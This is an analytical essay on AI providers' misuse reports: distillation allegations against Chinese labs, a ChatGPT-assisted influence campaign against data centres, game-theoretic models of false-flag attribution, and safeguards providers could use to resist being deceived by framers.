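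A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences before Chinese companies can use large amounts of advanced American computing power in data centres abroad. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls, says the purpose is to stop companies from getting around existing chip controls by working remotely through third countries. Its announcement doesn't mention distillation, although news reports often discuss the two together. The distillation reports may have made officials keener on the rule, but the bureau's stated reason for it would exist without them.

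The administration released the rule three days before Trump and Xi Jinping were due to attend a summit in Shenzhen, so it was sometimes willing to upset Beijing.

American providers' own defences seem to have hurt Chinese developers before any government penalty for distillation did. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people saying that Z.AI missed the planned release of its next flagship model, partly because safeguards against distillation had improved. A provider can therefore hurt a foreign company without persuading any government, and could also hurt a company it wrongly suspected.

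China's internet regulator reportedly began investigating Moonshot and DeepSeek within weeks of Anthropic's longer distillation report in September 2026, which was the clearest official reaction to the report.

### What outsiders can confirm

Some evidence for the distillation allegations comes from sources other than American companies. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents and other documents, and found researchers openly describing the practice. In one project, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 bilingual training examples for one of Alibaba's models.

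These documents would be very hard for a foreign deceiver to plant. They show that distillation of American models is common in China, but not that DeepSeek or Moonshot used fraudulent accounts. Outsiders still depend on the providers for evidence of that, and the providers have to work out who was behind the resellers and relays that carried much of the traffic.

There is less evidence that the Chinese state directed the distillation of American models. Official documents encourage companies to use distillation but don't tell them to use it on American models. A company could have followed the policy by distilling its own larger model.

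It is also unclear how much distillation helped Chinese developers. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, data and model design had mattered too. Neither side has published evidence that settles the question, and the answer affects how much a crackdown would achieve.

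### The campaign against data centres

OpenAI's 10 June 2026 report on Chinese accounts that opposed American data centres described two groups of ChatGPT users. Members of the "Data Center Bandwagon" group probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. They asked ChatGPT for comments and comic strips that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills, and apparently fake accounts posted the results on X beside links to real news stories. The other group made cartoons attacking American tariffs. OpenAI connected it to X accounts that falsely claimed hackers had obtained ChatGPT users' data, so OpenAI was itself a target of the activity it reported.

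OpenAI found "no evidence of meaningful breakout", meaning no evidence that the posts spread far beyond the operation's own accounts. CyberScoop's *‘Likely’ Chinese influence operation tried to use ChatGPT to stir debate* reports that the company rated the two campaigns 1 and 2 on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation has spread. Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator, stressed that the operation hadn't created the debate about data centres and showed no sign of having influenced it.

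On the same day, Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign efforts to turn Americans against data centres. His letter, published in his office's *Cotton to DOJ* (2026), doesn't mention OpenAI. The Washington Times (2026) covered his request and OpenAI's findings in one article, which could easily have given readers the impression that one prompted the other. Cotton relied partly on a report by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank that promotes Bitcoin. The institute claimed that Chinese state media, foreign billionaires and American nonprofits were campaigning against AI.

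House Republicans had cited the same think tank about a week earlier, when they asked the FBI and White House advisers to look into foreign influence on the issue. WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* reports that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum had complained about foreign propaganda in May. Some politicians were therefore already pushing for an investigation before OpenAI published its report. The report gave them a better source, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Adds Fuel to Republican Drive* makes roughly this point when it calls the report "a considerable boon".

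OpenAI's report was a better source because the institute's evidence was thin. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* found that the institute's report offered little direct evidence of a coordinated campaign. Some of its examples were Chinese state media stories about rising energy costs. WIRED points out that American outlets had also covered those costs many times. OpenAI had evidence of real Chinese accounts, but they were few and ineffective. Anyone who cited both reports could combine the large scale the institute claimed with OpenAI's stronger evidence.

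### How 200 accounts became 200,000

In late August, X said it had found a suspected Chinese network of about 200,000 fake accounts, and that about 200 of them had posted about AI and energy.

Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, searched a database of suspended accounts for "capacityauction", an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots, and found 90 posts, all from January. At least 59 of the accounts had received no engagement. According to The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*, Linvill also recognised some of the posts from OpenAI's June report, so the campaign was not new. Far more people learned of the campaign from X's announcement, which had 3.2 million views, than from the posts themselves.

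Some headlines made the Chinese operation sound much larger than it was. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) says in its text, despite the headline, that ordinary Americans' opposition is "very real". Berrien's *X Smashes Massive Chinese Bot Army Targeting American Energy, AI Supremacy* led with the 200,000 accounts and only later mentioned that a smaller unit had posted about AI. Renée DiResta, who used to study such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, noticed politicians exaggerating in the same way, and warns in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact".

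Americans had many reasons of their own to oppose data centres. In a University of Pennsylvania survey in early August, 61 percent opposed building new ones in their area, up 12 points since the start of the year. The fake accounts' main complaint was at least partly true. TechSpot cites a Bloomberg finding that electricity prices had risen by up to 267 percent near data centres. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had halted many projects and told Fox News that his decision had nothing to do with China.

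A small campaign that looks foreign can harm people who never saw it, because once a company exposes it, anyone who sincerely holds the same opinion may have to explain that China isn't behind them. Alliance for a Better Utah, a local group that opposed a large data centre project, was accused of having Chinese backing even before OpenAI's report came out. NPR (2026) checked the group's tax records and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade. The group made a fundraising video mocking the claim. It could also point to years of public accounts, which a few neighbours with a petition would not have.

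DiResta compares this with the aftermath of 2016, when some people on the American left dismissed real opponents as Russian bots. If a third country had posted the same cartoons in China's name, it would have done the same harm to local critics and to China's reputation. The posts could have had this effect without an audience, as long as an investigator found them and a company published the finding. A state might still not think this worth the trouble.

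### An operation that made little sense

The operators of the data-centre campaign used an American company's AI to attack American AI, although China has capable models that OpenAI couldn't have monitored. OpenAI called this ironic and said it couldn't determine the reason. It had reported in February that other Chinese operators favoured Chinese models running on their own machines.

The subject was also an odd choice. Linvill said in June that Chinese bots were posting little about data centres, and that Chinese state media seemed more interested in promoting China's own data centres. Each account he found had posted two or three times before X suspended it, which is hardly enough to persuade anyone.

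OpenAI's evidence fits a Chinese contractor better than a false flag, though these oddities might make a reader suspect one, especially since the American AI industry gained more from the exposure than China did from the posts. The data-centre users also tried to harass several Chinese dissidents and polished work reports about keeping fake accounts alive on Facebook, and somebody framing China would have had little need for so much routine work. A contractor may also be paid for the number of posts rather than their effect, which would explain their low quality.

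The choice of target also has a precedent. According to FDD (2026), an American think tank, Chinese-run accounts posed as Texans in 2022 to oppose plants for processing rare earths, metals whose market China dominates. This makes a campaign against another industry that competes with China's less strange.

### The providers' own interests

Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, said that every report he had seen on Chinese data-centre propaganda came from a technology company with a "vested interest" in building data centres. OpenAI needs data centres to run its models, as do the companies of X's owner, Elon Musk. The Next Web (2026) called the timing of OpenAI's report convenient, because OpenAI was pressing for faster data-centre construction and presenting it as part of a contest with China.

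The distillation reports involve an even more direct conflict of interest, because the accused companies compete with the ones accusing them. DeepSeek and Moonshot offer capable models at low prices, and restrictions on them would leave more customers for Anthropic and OpenAI. In April 2026, two House committees began investigating why American firms were adopting such models. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) says the inquiry covered possible unauthorised distillation and whether buyers had to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. Even without a ban, American providers would gain if buyers came to see the cheap models as stolen goods.

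According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, executives from OpenAI and Anthropic also told the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which advanced the model theft bill, that they had detected distillation. Providers also sell their models to governments, which gives them a reason to seem useful against those governments' rivals.

These interests are more likely to affect which cases a company publishes, when it publishes them and how important it makes them sound than whether the findings are true. Anthropic's September 2026 report lists distillation among seven areas of harm, alongside biological misuse and weapons development, although distillation is at least partly a commercial grievance. In its June report, OpenAI is careful about what the Chinese accounts achieved, but calls the campaign significant because its target was "a foundation of US technological leadership". A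 reader can accept OpenAI's evidence about the accounts without agreeing that they mattered that much.

The providers' best defence is that only they have the data. Outsiders can't see prompts, login records or links between accounts, so the public would often learn nothing if companies with a stake in the matter kept quiet. OpenAI also published facts that didn't suit it, including the campaign's failure, which a company that only wanted to discredit opponents of data centres could have left out. Anthropic disclosed that its own product had carried out most of a serious attack, though Congress praised it for the disclosure.

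A company that holds the only copy of the data can still let others examine it, as Twitter did when it gave outside researchers data on the networks it removed. In 2022 it shared posts from six networks, three Chinese and three Iranian, that had targeted the American midterm elections. DiResta and her colleagues found that about 84 percent of the 705,864 tweets had received no likes, and they also discussed the limits of Twitter's attribution. AI providers would have to withhold more, because conversations with a chatbot are more private than tweets, but they could share some of the evidence.

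Another defence is that providers also report on actors from states friendly to the US. Anthropic's September report covered Emirati officials and a French advertising agency, and one of OpenAI's reports covered apparently Philippine spammers. These cases make it hard to argue that the companies publish only findings that suit the US government.

But an American provider risks very little by naming an agency in France, and none of these cases involved the American government. The Stanford researchers did investigate covert operations run by contractors linked to the Pentagon. A similar report from OpenAI or Anthropic would be much stronger evidence of independence.

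## Would a state gain by framing a rival?

A state could gain a lot by framing a rival through an AI provider, but only if several other parties acted as it wanted. A state that only wanted to hide its role in an operation it was running anyway would depend on them much less. Blaming a rival therefore makes more sense as a by-product of hiding than as the purpose of an operation.

### Gains and costs

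Suppose again that state A poses as state B on an AI platform. C is a third country that might punish B.

| What A could gain | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Penalties on B, such as sanctions | The provider notices the account, blames B and tells someone, and C acts on it |
| A quarrel between B and C | C penalises B, and B retaliates |
| Cover for a real operation | Investigators blame B, or at least never reach A |
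| Distrust of all attributions | People learn that someone framed B, or start to suspect that framing is common |

Cover is the easiest of these to get. A would lose nothing if the provider never noticed the account, because A wanted the operation to succeed unseen. Distrust is unusual because a failed attempt to frame the rival could produce it. If investigators exposed the trick without finding out who was behind it, people would have a reason to doubt every later misuse report, which might be useful to a state that providers often accuse.

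Getting B penalised takes more steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the provider has a 50 percent chance of noticing the account, a 30 percent chance of then blaming B, and a 50 percent chance of publishing that finding. If C then has a 10 percent chance of acting on it, the chance of a penalty is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.75 percent. For A to break even, the penalty would have to be worth more than 130 times the cost of the operation.

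A controls very little of this, because a provider may ban the account without naming a government or publishing the case.

If someone exposed A's attempt to frame B, B would have a real grievance and C would know that A had tried to manipulate it. Either might retaliate. Analysts would also re-examine A's other operations for the same methods. The most convincing evidence would also put A's most valuable intelligence sources at risk. For example, an unpublished document from B's ministry might persuade a provider that B was responsible, but it could also show B that A had a spy in the ministry.

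### How a suspected state gives others cover

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender who faces several possible attackers. At most one of them gets a chance to attack and decides whether to take it. The defender then sees a signal of who attacked, which represents everything it knows about the attack, such as the targets, the servers and the language of the code. The signal can point to the wrong attacker, miss a real attack or raise a false alarm.

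An attacker gains something from attacking but loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender gets a benefit *y* from retaliating, but also pays a cost of 1 if it picks an innocent target. If *β* is the probability that a suspect is guilty, given the signal, retaliation is worthwhile when

*β* > 1 − *y*

A defender whose *y* is 0.25 therefore retaliates only if it is more than 75 percent sure.

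A small example with invented numbers shows how B's reputation can protect A. Suppose that 80 percent of A's attacks leave a certain trace, and so do 20 percent of B's. If A and B attack equally often, a defender who finds the trace will be 80 percent sure that A is guilty, and will retaliate. But if B attacks four times as often as A, its attacks will leave the trace as many times as A's do. The defender will then be only 50 percent sure and will do nothing, so A's attack will go unpunished because B has become more aggressive. Knowing this, A will attack more often too.

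Baliga and colleagues then let one attacker imitate the others. Other things being equal, it prefers to imitate states that are more aggressive, easier to detect, easier to identify or easier to imitate. A state that is easy to identify is useful to imitate because investigators usually recognise its real attacks. Evidence pointing to such a state is therefore usually right, and investigators have little reason to look further. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky argue that North Korea was an attractive scapegoat for the 2018 Olympic attack because people already suspected it after the hacking of Sony Pictures.

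An imitator can also overuse a disguise. If A always posed as B, the defender would learn to suspect A whenever the evidence pointed to B.

Detecting more attacks doesn't always help the defender. In one of the paper's examples, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and needs to be more than 75 percent sure who attacked before it retaliates. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks, but when it does detect an attack, it is sure enough to retaliate. Then it learns to detect every Israeli attack, but a third of them now look Saudi. Iran can now be only 50 percent sure when an attack looks Saudi and 67 percent sure when it looks Israeli, so it stops retaliating, and both countries attack whenever they can. AI companies could have a similar effect if they exposed many more operations without getting better at identifying the sponsors.

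### The blame game

A country that believes it knows who attacked it may still prefer to say nothing. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017) model this choice in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*. In their model, an attacker is vulnerable if blame would hurt it. A victim gains by blaming a vulnerable attacker but looks weak if it blames one it can't hurt. Silence also has a downside, because the public may expect a response.

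A victim that doesn't know which kind of attacker it faces should blame the suspect if

*v* > (*C* − *n*) ÷ (*g* + *C*)

Here *v* is the probability that the suspect is vulnerable, *g* is the gain from blaming a vulnerable suspect, *C* is the loss from blaming an invulnerable one, and *n* is the loss from staying silent. If *g* is 2, *C* is 4 and *n* is 1, the victim should blame the suspect when *v* is above 50 percent. If a public outcry raises *n* to 3, the threshold falls to 17 percent.

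A misuse report could therefore help a framer just by making it more embarrassing for officials to stay silent, even if it didn't change any official's mind about who was guilty.

But even a victim that is completely fooled may decide not to act. Edwards and colleagues note that when Israel destroyed a nuclear facility Syria was building, Syria did not immediately acknowledge the attack, let alone blame Israel, because retaliation might have led to a larger conflict. The United States showed similar caution when it delayed blacklisting DeepSeek.

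Other models include risks for the deceiver. *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) studies games in which lying carries a penalty or may set off a detector. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) finds that a defender who can't attribute attacks reliably may still gain by sending deliberately unclear signals about its power to retaliate. Edwards and colleagues point out that countries also have a reason to exaggerate how well they can trace attacks. A state considering framing a rival would find it hard to tell how much of this was bluff, and that uncertainty might deter a cautious state.

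### What the models leave out

Parts of these models fit AI misuse well. Several suspects are plausible, the evidence is uncertain, and attackers know roughly how investigators work because the providers publish accounts of their cases.

The biggest mismatch is that an attacker in Baliga and colleagues' model imitates another state only to escape blame, and gains nothing if the defender punishes that state. The model therefore explains why A might use B's reputation as cover, but not why A would try to get B punished.

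A state that wants a rival punished might also choose a different state to frame than one that only wants cover. Suppose investigators don't consider framing, and they judge the planted evidence to be four times as likely if B is guilty as if B is innocent. If they already thought B was 95 percent likely to be guilty, the evidence would raise that only to 99 percent. If they started at 5 percent, it would raise that only to 17 percent. If they started at 50 percent, they would reach 80 percent, which might be enough for a government to act. A state that wants a rival punished therefore gains most by imitating one that people half suspect, whereas a state that only wants cover does better to imitate the one people already suspect most.

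The models also have a single defender who sees the evidence, decides whether to retaliate and suffers the consequences of mistakes. On an AI platform, the provider sees the evidence, a government imposes the penalty and the wrongly accused country suffers most of the harm. A provider would lose some credibility if the mistake became public, but it has less reason to be careful than the defender in the models.

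Edwards and colleagues also leave out cases in which the victim knows the suspect is innocent but blames it anyway. A government that wanted an excuse to restrict a rival's AI companies might not look hard for mistakes in a report that provided the excuse.

### Could a report set two countries against each other?

Cold War strategists worried about catalytic war, in which a third country would secretly provoke the United States and the Soviet Union into fighting each other. Catalytic conflict is the same idea on any scale, from a trade dispute to a war.

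Edwards and colleagues work out when a third party or an accident could end a peace between two countries. The victim must be willing to blame the other country, which is innocent, and that country must then find it worthwhile to attack in return. Peace is stable in their game only if each country is vulnerable to the other's blame. But this vulnerability also makes blame worthwhile, which gives a third country an opportunity to end the peace.

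Something like this nearly happened by accident in 1998. According to Baliga and colleagues, the American military found intruders in its computers while preparing for possible action against Iraq. The attacks came through Abu Dhabi, and investigators initially blamed Iraq. The United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. They had no plan to start a war, but officials already expected trouble from Iraq and were ready to believe it was responsible.

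Baliga and colleagues suggest that wrong attribution could also stop a conflict from spreading. If C wrongly blamed B for something A had done and secretly hacked B in revenge, B might not know whom to hit back. That confusion would not arise after a public misuse report, because B would know who had accused it and who had imposed sanctions.

An AI misuse report is unlikely to trigger a war, mainly because it comes out too slowly. Anthropic published its GTG-1002 report two months after detecting the campaign. In that time, a government in a military crisis could have consulted its own intelligence services. A private warning from an AI company to the authorities would be more dangerous, because it could arrive within hours.

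A false report could more plausibly worsen an existing dispute. Associated Press (2026) reported that on 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the American cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese AI developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to discuss AI a few weeks later, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. There is no sign that anyone planted evidence in this case, but a false report at such a moment could help spoil talks or justify sanctions that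 some officials already wanted.

### Why bother?

Sceptics can argue that framing a state such as Russia or China is a waste of effort, because these states already misuse AI so much that a fake case would hardly change anybody's opinion of them. In the six months before its September 2026 report, Anthropic disrupted a series of hacking operations by suspected state-sponsored groups and other actors.

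That is a good argument against faking more of what the rival already does. But a framer might invent something worse. A government that tolerates espionage might not tolerate an attack on hospitals, so faking one could matter even if the rival's real espionage was common. Timing could matter too, for example if the fake came just before a summit. The argument is also weaker for countries that seldom appear in misuse reports.

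Another objection is that hiding takes less work and carries less risk than framing a rival. A state that wants to avoid blame only has to leave investigators unsure who was responsible, whereas framing requires convincing them that a rival was. This is probably the main reason that the published cases contain so many disguises and no known attempt to frame a state through a provider.

But a state that needs a disguise anyway may need little extra effort to choose one that points to someone else, as the Russian officers accused of the Olympic attack apparently did. A crude disguise of this kind would also take little effort on an AI platform, though it would be less likely to survive a proper investigation than an imitation that took months of work.

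Intelligence services are another obstacle to framing a rival. They can compare a provider's findings with intercepted messages, informants and other evidence that the framer can't reach, as American officials apparently did after the Olympic attack. If the framer fooled only the provider, a government that checked might never penalize the rival.

These checks protect some countries better than others. Many governments don't have intelligence services that can test an American company's claim. Those that can may keep the result secret to protect their sources, while legislators, journalists and allies keep using the published report. Officials may also check less thoroughly when a report supports a policy they already favour.

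The sceptics are probably right about operations whose only purpose is to frame someone, because the chance of success is low and the framer has little control over the outcome. Their case is weaker when a state is already running an operation and can blame a rival with little extra effort.

### When the accused says it was framed

An accused state can get some of the benefit of a false flag just by saying that someone framed it. China has done this at length over Volt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for hackers who got into networks at American ports, water utilities, airports and other infrastructure. The United States says the hackers work for the Chinese state.

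China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center (CVERC) and two partners published three reports on Volt Typhoon in 2024. *China says the US is framing other countries for espionage operations* (Cimpanu, 2024) summarises them. In April, CVERC argued that Volt Typhoon was a ransomware gang, because some of its tools resembled those of a gang called Dark Power. In July, it said that American agencies had invented the threat to get more money from Congress. In October, it added that the United States had a tool for planting false clues.

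That tool is Marble, part of a collection of CIA hacking software that WikiLeaks published in 2017. According to The Hacker News (2017), the release contained 676 files of source code. Marble scrambles readable text in malware so that investigators can't easily link it to the CIA. The code also includes test samples in Chinese, Russian, Korean, Arabic and Farsi. WikiLeaks said the CIA could use these to pose as, for example, a Chinese programmer trying to hide the use of Chinese.

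Experts interviewed in CyberScoop's *WikiLeaks is probably exaggerating what's in its latest CIA leak* doubted this. Much of the foreign text was gibberish, which might fool an antivirus program but not someone who could read the language. The researcher Jonathan Nichols also pointed out that analysts could reverse the scrambling and recognise its pattern. He thought an agency planning a serious false flag would do better to hire programmers who spoke the language.

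Marble is still some evidence for China's general point, because it shows that the CIA had a tool for disguising where its malware came from. Jake Williams, another of the experts, said that if the agency had used it widely, the leak could reveal CIA operations that investigators had blamed on someone else. But having such a tool doesn't prove that the CIA framed anyone, and nothing in the leak connects Marble to Volt Typhoon.

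CVERC's *Volt Typhoon III* (2024) does not make that connection either. It relies on an inference, although its abstract promises "ironclad evidence". It describes what Marble can do, cites leaked American and allied documents that list deception among the methods of influence operations, and concludes that Volt Typhoon must be an example of such deception. By the same reasoning, the CIA would be responsible for any attack that seemed to come from China.

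The three reports are also hard to reconcile. Beijing Review, a Chinese state magazine, tries to do so by saying American agencies exploited a real ransomware group to frame China. But if criminals carried out the attacks and American officials merely wrongly blamed China, nobody needed Marble to disguise American malware. Cimpanu adds that the Chinese reports contain no malware samples or indicators that other analysts could check, whereas the United States and its allies release both when they accuse Chinese groups. He thinks the United States probably does run false flags, but that Volt Typhoon is definitely not one of them.

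In *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*, Schneier (2025) quotes a Wall Street Journal story about a secret meeting in December 2024, where a Chinese official made "indirect and somewhat ambiguous" remarks. Most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission and a warning about Taiwan. This is weaker evidence than the malware and servers, because the sources are unnamed and come from the side that made the accusation. It still fits the technical evidence much better than China's changing explanations do.

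Marble has also been useful to people defending Russia. The Council on Foreign Relations (2017) reported that Twitter bots were using the CIA leaks to claim that the agency had hacked the Democratic National Committee with Russian malware to make Russia look guilty. After WikiLeaks released Marble, some people claimed that it proved this.

China has responded to AI misuse reports more simply. The day after Anthropic published its GTG-1002 report, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said he was not familiar with it but objected to "accusations made without evidence", according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). Lin had a point about the missing evidence, but that doesn't show China was innocent, and he didn't say anyone had framed China.

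China answered the distillation accusations more fully. Xinhua reported that the commerce ministry called them groundless, but also defended distillation as a common practice and said that American companies had distilled Chinese models. According to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning had not read the specific reports and credited China's progress to self-reliance. Neither the commerce ministry nor Mao suggested that another country had set up the fraudulent accounts, a claim that would have been hard to reconcile with the ministry's defense of distillation.

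### Why doubt helps the guilty

A guilty state can escape punishment by raising some doubt, without convincing anyone that it was framed. Suppose a government thinks state B is 80 percent likely to be responsible and will impose sanctions only if it is more than 75 percent sure. If B's denials persuade officials to allow a 10 percent chance of framing, and they reduce their other estimates in proportion, the probability that B is guilty falls to 72 percent. B then escapes sanctions even though officials still think it is probably lying.

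Actual false flags make such denials more believable. Baliga and colleagues suggest that the United States has been reluctant to retaliate for attacks traced to China partly because other countries have a reason to launch attacks through Chinese computers. In 2009, researchers traced a worldwide spying network called GhostNet to China. They suspected the Chinese government but could not rule out that another state was operating from Chinese territory to mislead them. China would benefit from that doubt whether or not it was guilty.

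A state can also deny an accusation much more easily than its accuser can answer the denial. A spokesperson can raise the possibility of framing in one sentence, while the accuser may have to reveal an informant or a secret method to refute it. An AI company might have to publish private conversations or show attackers how it caught them. If it refuses, honest experts may doubt the finding too. Edwards and colleagues recall that many experts doubted that North Korea was responsible for the Sony attack until the FBI released more evidence.

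A state that claims too often to have been framed becomes harder to believe. China's reports on Volt Typhoon have given people a reason to dismiss its next such claim, even if it is true, which makes China a more attractive country to frame.

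## How can misuse reporting be made harder to deceive?

A provider can guard against deception at every step between the first alert and the published report. The table lists the safeguards that could apply to the fictional account from the discussion of planted evidence. Its user spent two months writing deceptive emails to a port authority, twice mentioned a job at country B's transport ministry, and uploaded what looked like the ministry's paperwork.

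| Stage | Safeguard | Status in late 2026 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alert | Identity checks | Practice at Anthropic | Honest users lose some privacy |
| First alert | Asking a key's owner who used it | Practice in some cases | May warn a guilty owner |
| First alert | Grading tips | Practice in military intelligence, proposal for providers | A little staff time |
| Attribution | Treating users' words as claims | Practice, but uneven | Hours of reading original chats |
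| Attribution | Separate confidence levels | Partial practice | Findings that are harder to summarise |
| Attribution | Written framing hypothesis, opposing reviewer, planted test cases | Proposals | Slower cases and more staff |
| Sharing | Sending traces before conclusions | Proposal | Several days' delay |
| Publication | Indicators that others can check | Partial practice | Attackers learn what to change |
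| Publication | Stated alternatives, full corrections, a right of reply | Mostly proposals | Delay, and hints for future deceivers |

AI companies may already follow some of these proposals privately, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't describe doing so in their reports. Nobody has publicly tested any of these safeguards against an attempt to frame a state. The evidence on whether they work comes from related fields such as forensic science, and some of it is discouraging.

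### Checking the account and its owner

When Anthropic detects signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale of Claude or use from an unsupported country, it can require users to prove their identity, and it bans those who fail. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users need a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic rejects scans, screenshots and digital IDs. A contractor, Persona, holds the images, which Anthropic can view when reviewing an appeal.

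A check like this might stop an impostor who couldn't find a citizen of B willing to sit in front of a camera. But the criminal known as GTG-50020 got around similar checks on other companies' services by using a fake verification page that passed everything on to the real one. Victims completed a genuine identity check, and the criminal captured their documents and the approved session. A framer who captured such a session from someone in B would have a better disguise than if the check had never existed. Even when nobody interferes with the check, it identifies only the person who held the identity card, who may have been following someone else's orders.

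If the requests came through an API key, the provider also has to find out whether the key's owner sent them. A sudden change in the requests' subject, hours or network addresses may be a sign that the key was stolen. After the ShinyHunters thefts, Anthropic contacted victims as well as authorities and other companies. A guilty owner might start deleting records when questioned, so an investigator should save the logs and disable the key first. A sensible rule would be to name no customer in a misuse report until someone has asked the customer who else had access, or has written down why asking was too dangerous.

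### Grading a tip

Suppose the first alert was an anonymous email claiming that B's transport ministry was using the account to attack ports. NATO countries grade such information with the Admiralty code, which rates the source and the claim separately.

| Reliability of the source | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
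| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: cannot be judged | 6: cannot be judged |

Dragos, in *STANAG 2511*, quotes NATO's definitions from 2003. An A source is "tried and trusted", while a B source has been right before but leaves some doubt. An analyst rates the source and the claim separately so that a good reputation doesn't make a weak claim look stronger. An F for the source or a 6 for the claim means that the analyst has no basis for a judgement, as with most anonymous emails, so these aren't the worst marks.

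The email about the port would start as F6. If the investigator then opened the account and found the user talking about the ministry, as described in the email, that match would not justify raising the grade to F1. A 1 requires confirmation from an independent source, and whoever wrote the email could also have typed the messages in the account to make the tip look true.

Grading a tip takes minutes, and it would have made one published case clearer. Anthropic credited All Eyes on Wagner both with prompting its Central African investigation and with confirming who was involved. Anthropic could have graded the tip when it arrived, then again after its own checks, excluding anything the tipster had supplied.

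But people don't always use the code as intended. In an old American experiment, only about a quarter of the participants treated the two marks as independent, and they disagreed widely about how likely a report with a given grade was to be true. Analysts reportedly give most sources a B2, which sounds favourable but commits them to little. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of source reliability and information credibility*, asked 74 intelligence analysts and 175 other people to rate information that varied in both respects. Such experiments measure how people interpret the marks, but they don't test whether grading helps identify deceptive sources.

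### The suspect's own words

Much of the case against B consists of things the user typed, and an investigator should treat all of them, including confessions, as unverified claims. According to OpenAI, some users in a Cambodian romance scam gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice. They were probably telling the truth, but the investigators also had the scam messages.

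A claim made in a chat deserves more trust when it matches outside evidence that a stranger would have struggled to notice. The ChatGPT user who reported on the Chinese campaign against Japan's prime minister also described efforts to harass Li Ying, a dissident known online as Teacher Li. OpenAI found a single X account connected with both. It had replied nine times to one of Li's tweets in January 2025, sometimes with insults, and posted the hashtag of the campaign against the prime minister that November. A stranger could have read about either campaign, but would probably not have known that the same account took part in both.

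Software that summarises chats can present a user's claim as fact. A model summarising two months of chats may shorten "the user said they worked for the ministry" to "a ministry employee", and an analyst who reads only the summary won't know that the only evidence for the job is two remarks by the user. To prevent this, a provider could have its software label every item as typed by the user, uploaded by the user, recorded by the provider or found elsewhere, and link it to the original. A person would then read the original wherever the attribution depends on it. This might take a day for the port account and much longer for an account with thousands of chats.

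OpenAI looks for patterns rather than isolated exchanges. This protects investigators from being misled by a stray remark, but not by an operator who keeps up a false persona for two months.

### Deciding who did it

Attributing misuse to a state usually depends on several judgements all being right, which is less likely than any one of them being right. Suppose investigators are 95 percent sure that one team used the account throughout. If so, they think there is an 80 percent chance that the team works in B, and if it does, a 60 percent chance that it works for B's government. Multiplying the three gives 46 percent, so the accusation is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, even though each step sounds reasonable. This calculation leaves out less direct possibilities, such as B hiring foreigners.

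Separate confidence levels for the account, the operator and the sponsor would show readers how certain each attribution is. Anthropic already gives them in some cases. However, a journalist may shorten "probably in B, sponsor unknown" to "probably in B" because it makes a better headline.

Before naming a government, the team could also write a page on exactly how someone might have framed it, including where they would have got the ministry's unpublished budget. If the team tries and can't write a plausible account, it has a reason to reject framing rather than just an assumption that it didn't happen.

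A colleague who hasn't worked on the case could then argue against the finding, with the power to delay the report or weaken its wording. A study of only five fingerprint examiners suggests that this reviewer should study the evidence before hearing what the team concluded. In 2006 the psychologist Itiel Dror and two colleagues gave the examiners pairs of prints they had matched years earlier, but told them these were the prints the FBI had wrongly matched after the Madrid train bombings. Four of the five no longer called them a match. In this case the company couldn't hide B's name from the reviewer, because B's language and paperwork appear throughout the account.

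In experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, people who played devil's advocate stimulated less original thinking than people who really disagreed. A provider would therefore do better to give the job of arguing the other side to someone with sincere doubts than to rotate it.

Airports test baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to scans of real bags. A provider could similarly put invented cases in its investigators' queue, including some built to frame a country. Even if the team spotted the deception in 20 out of 20 tests, its true failure rate could be as high as 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The tests would also cover only tricks the testers had thought of.

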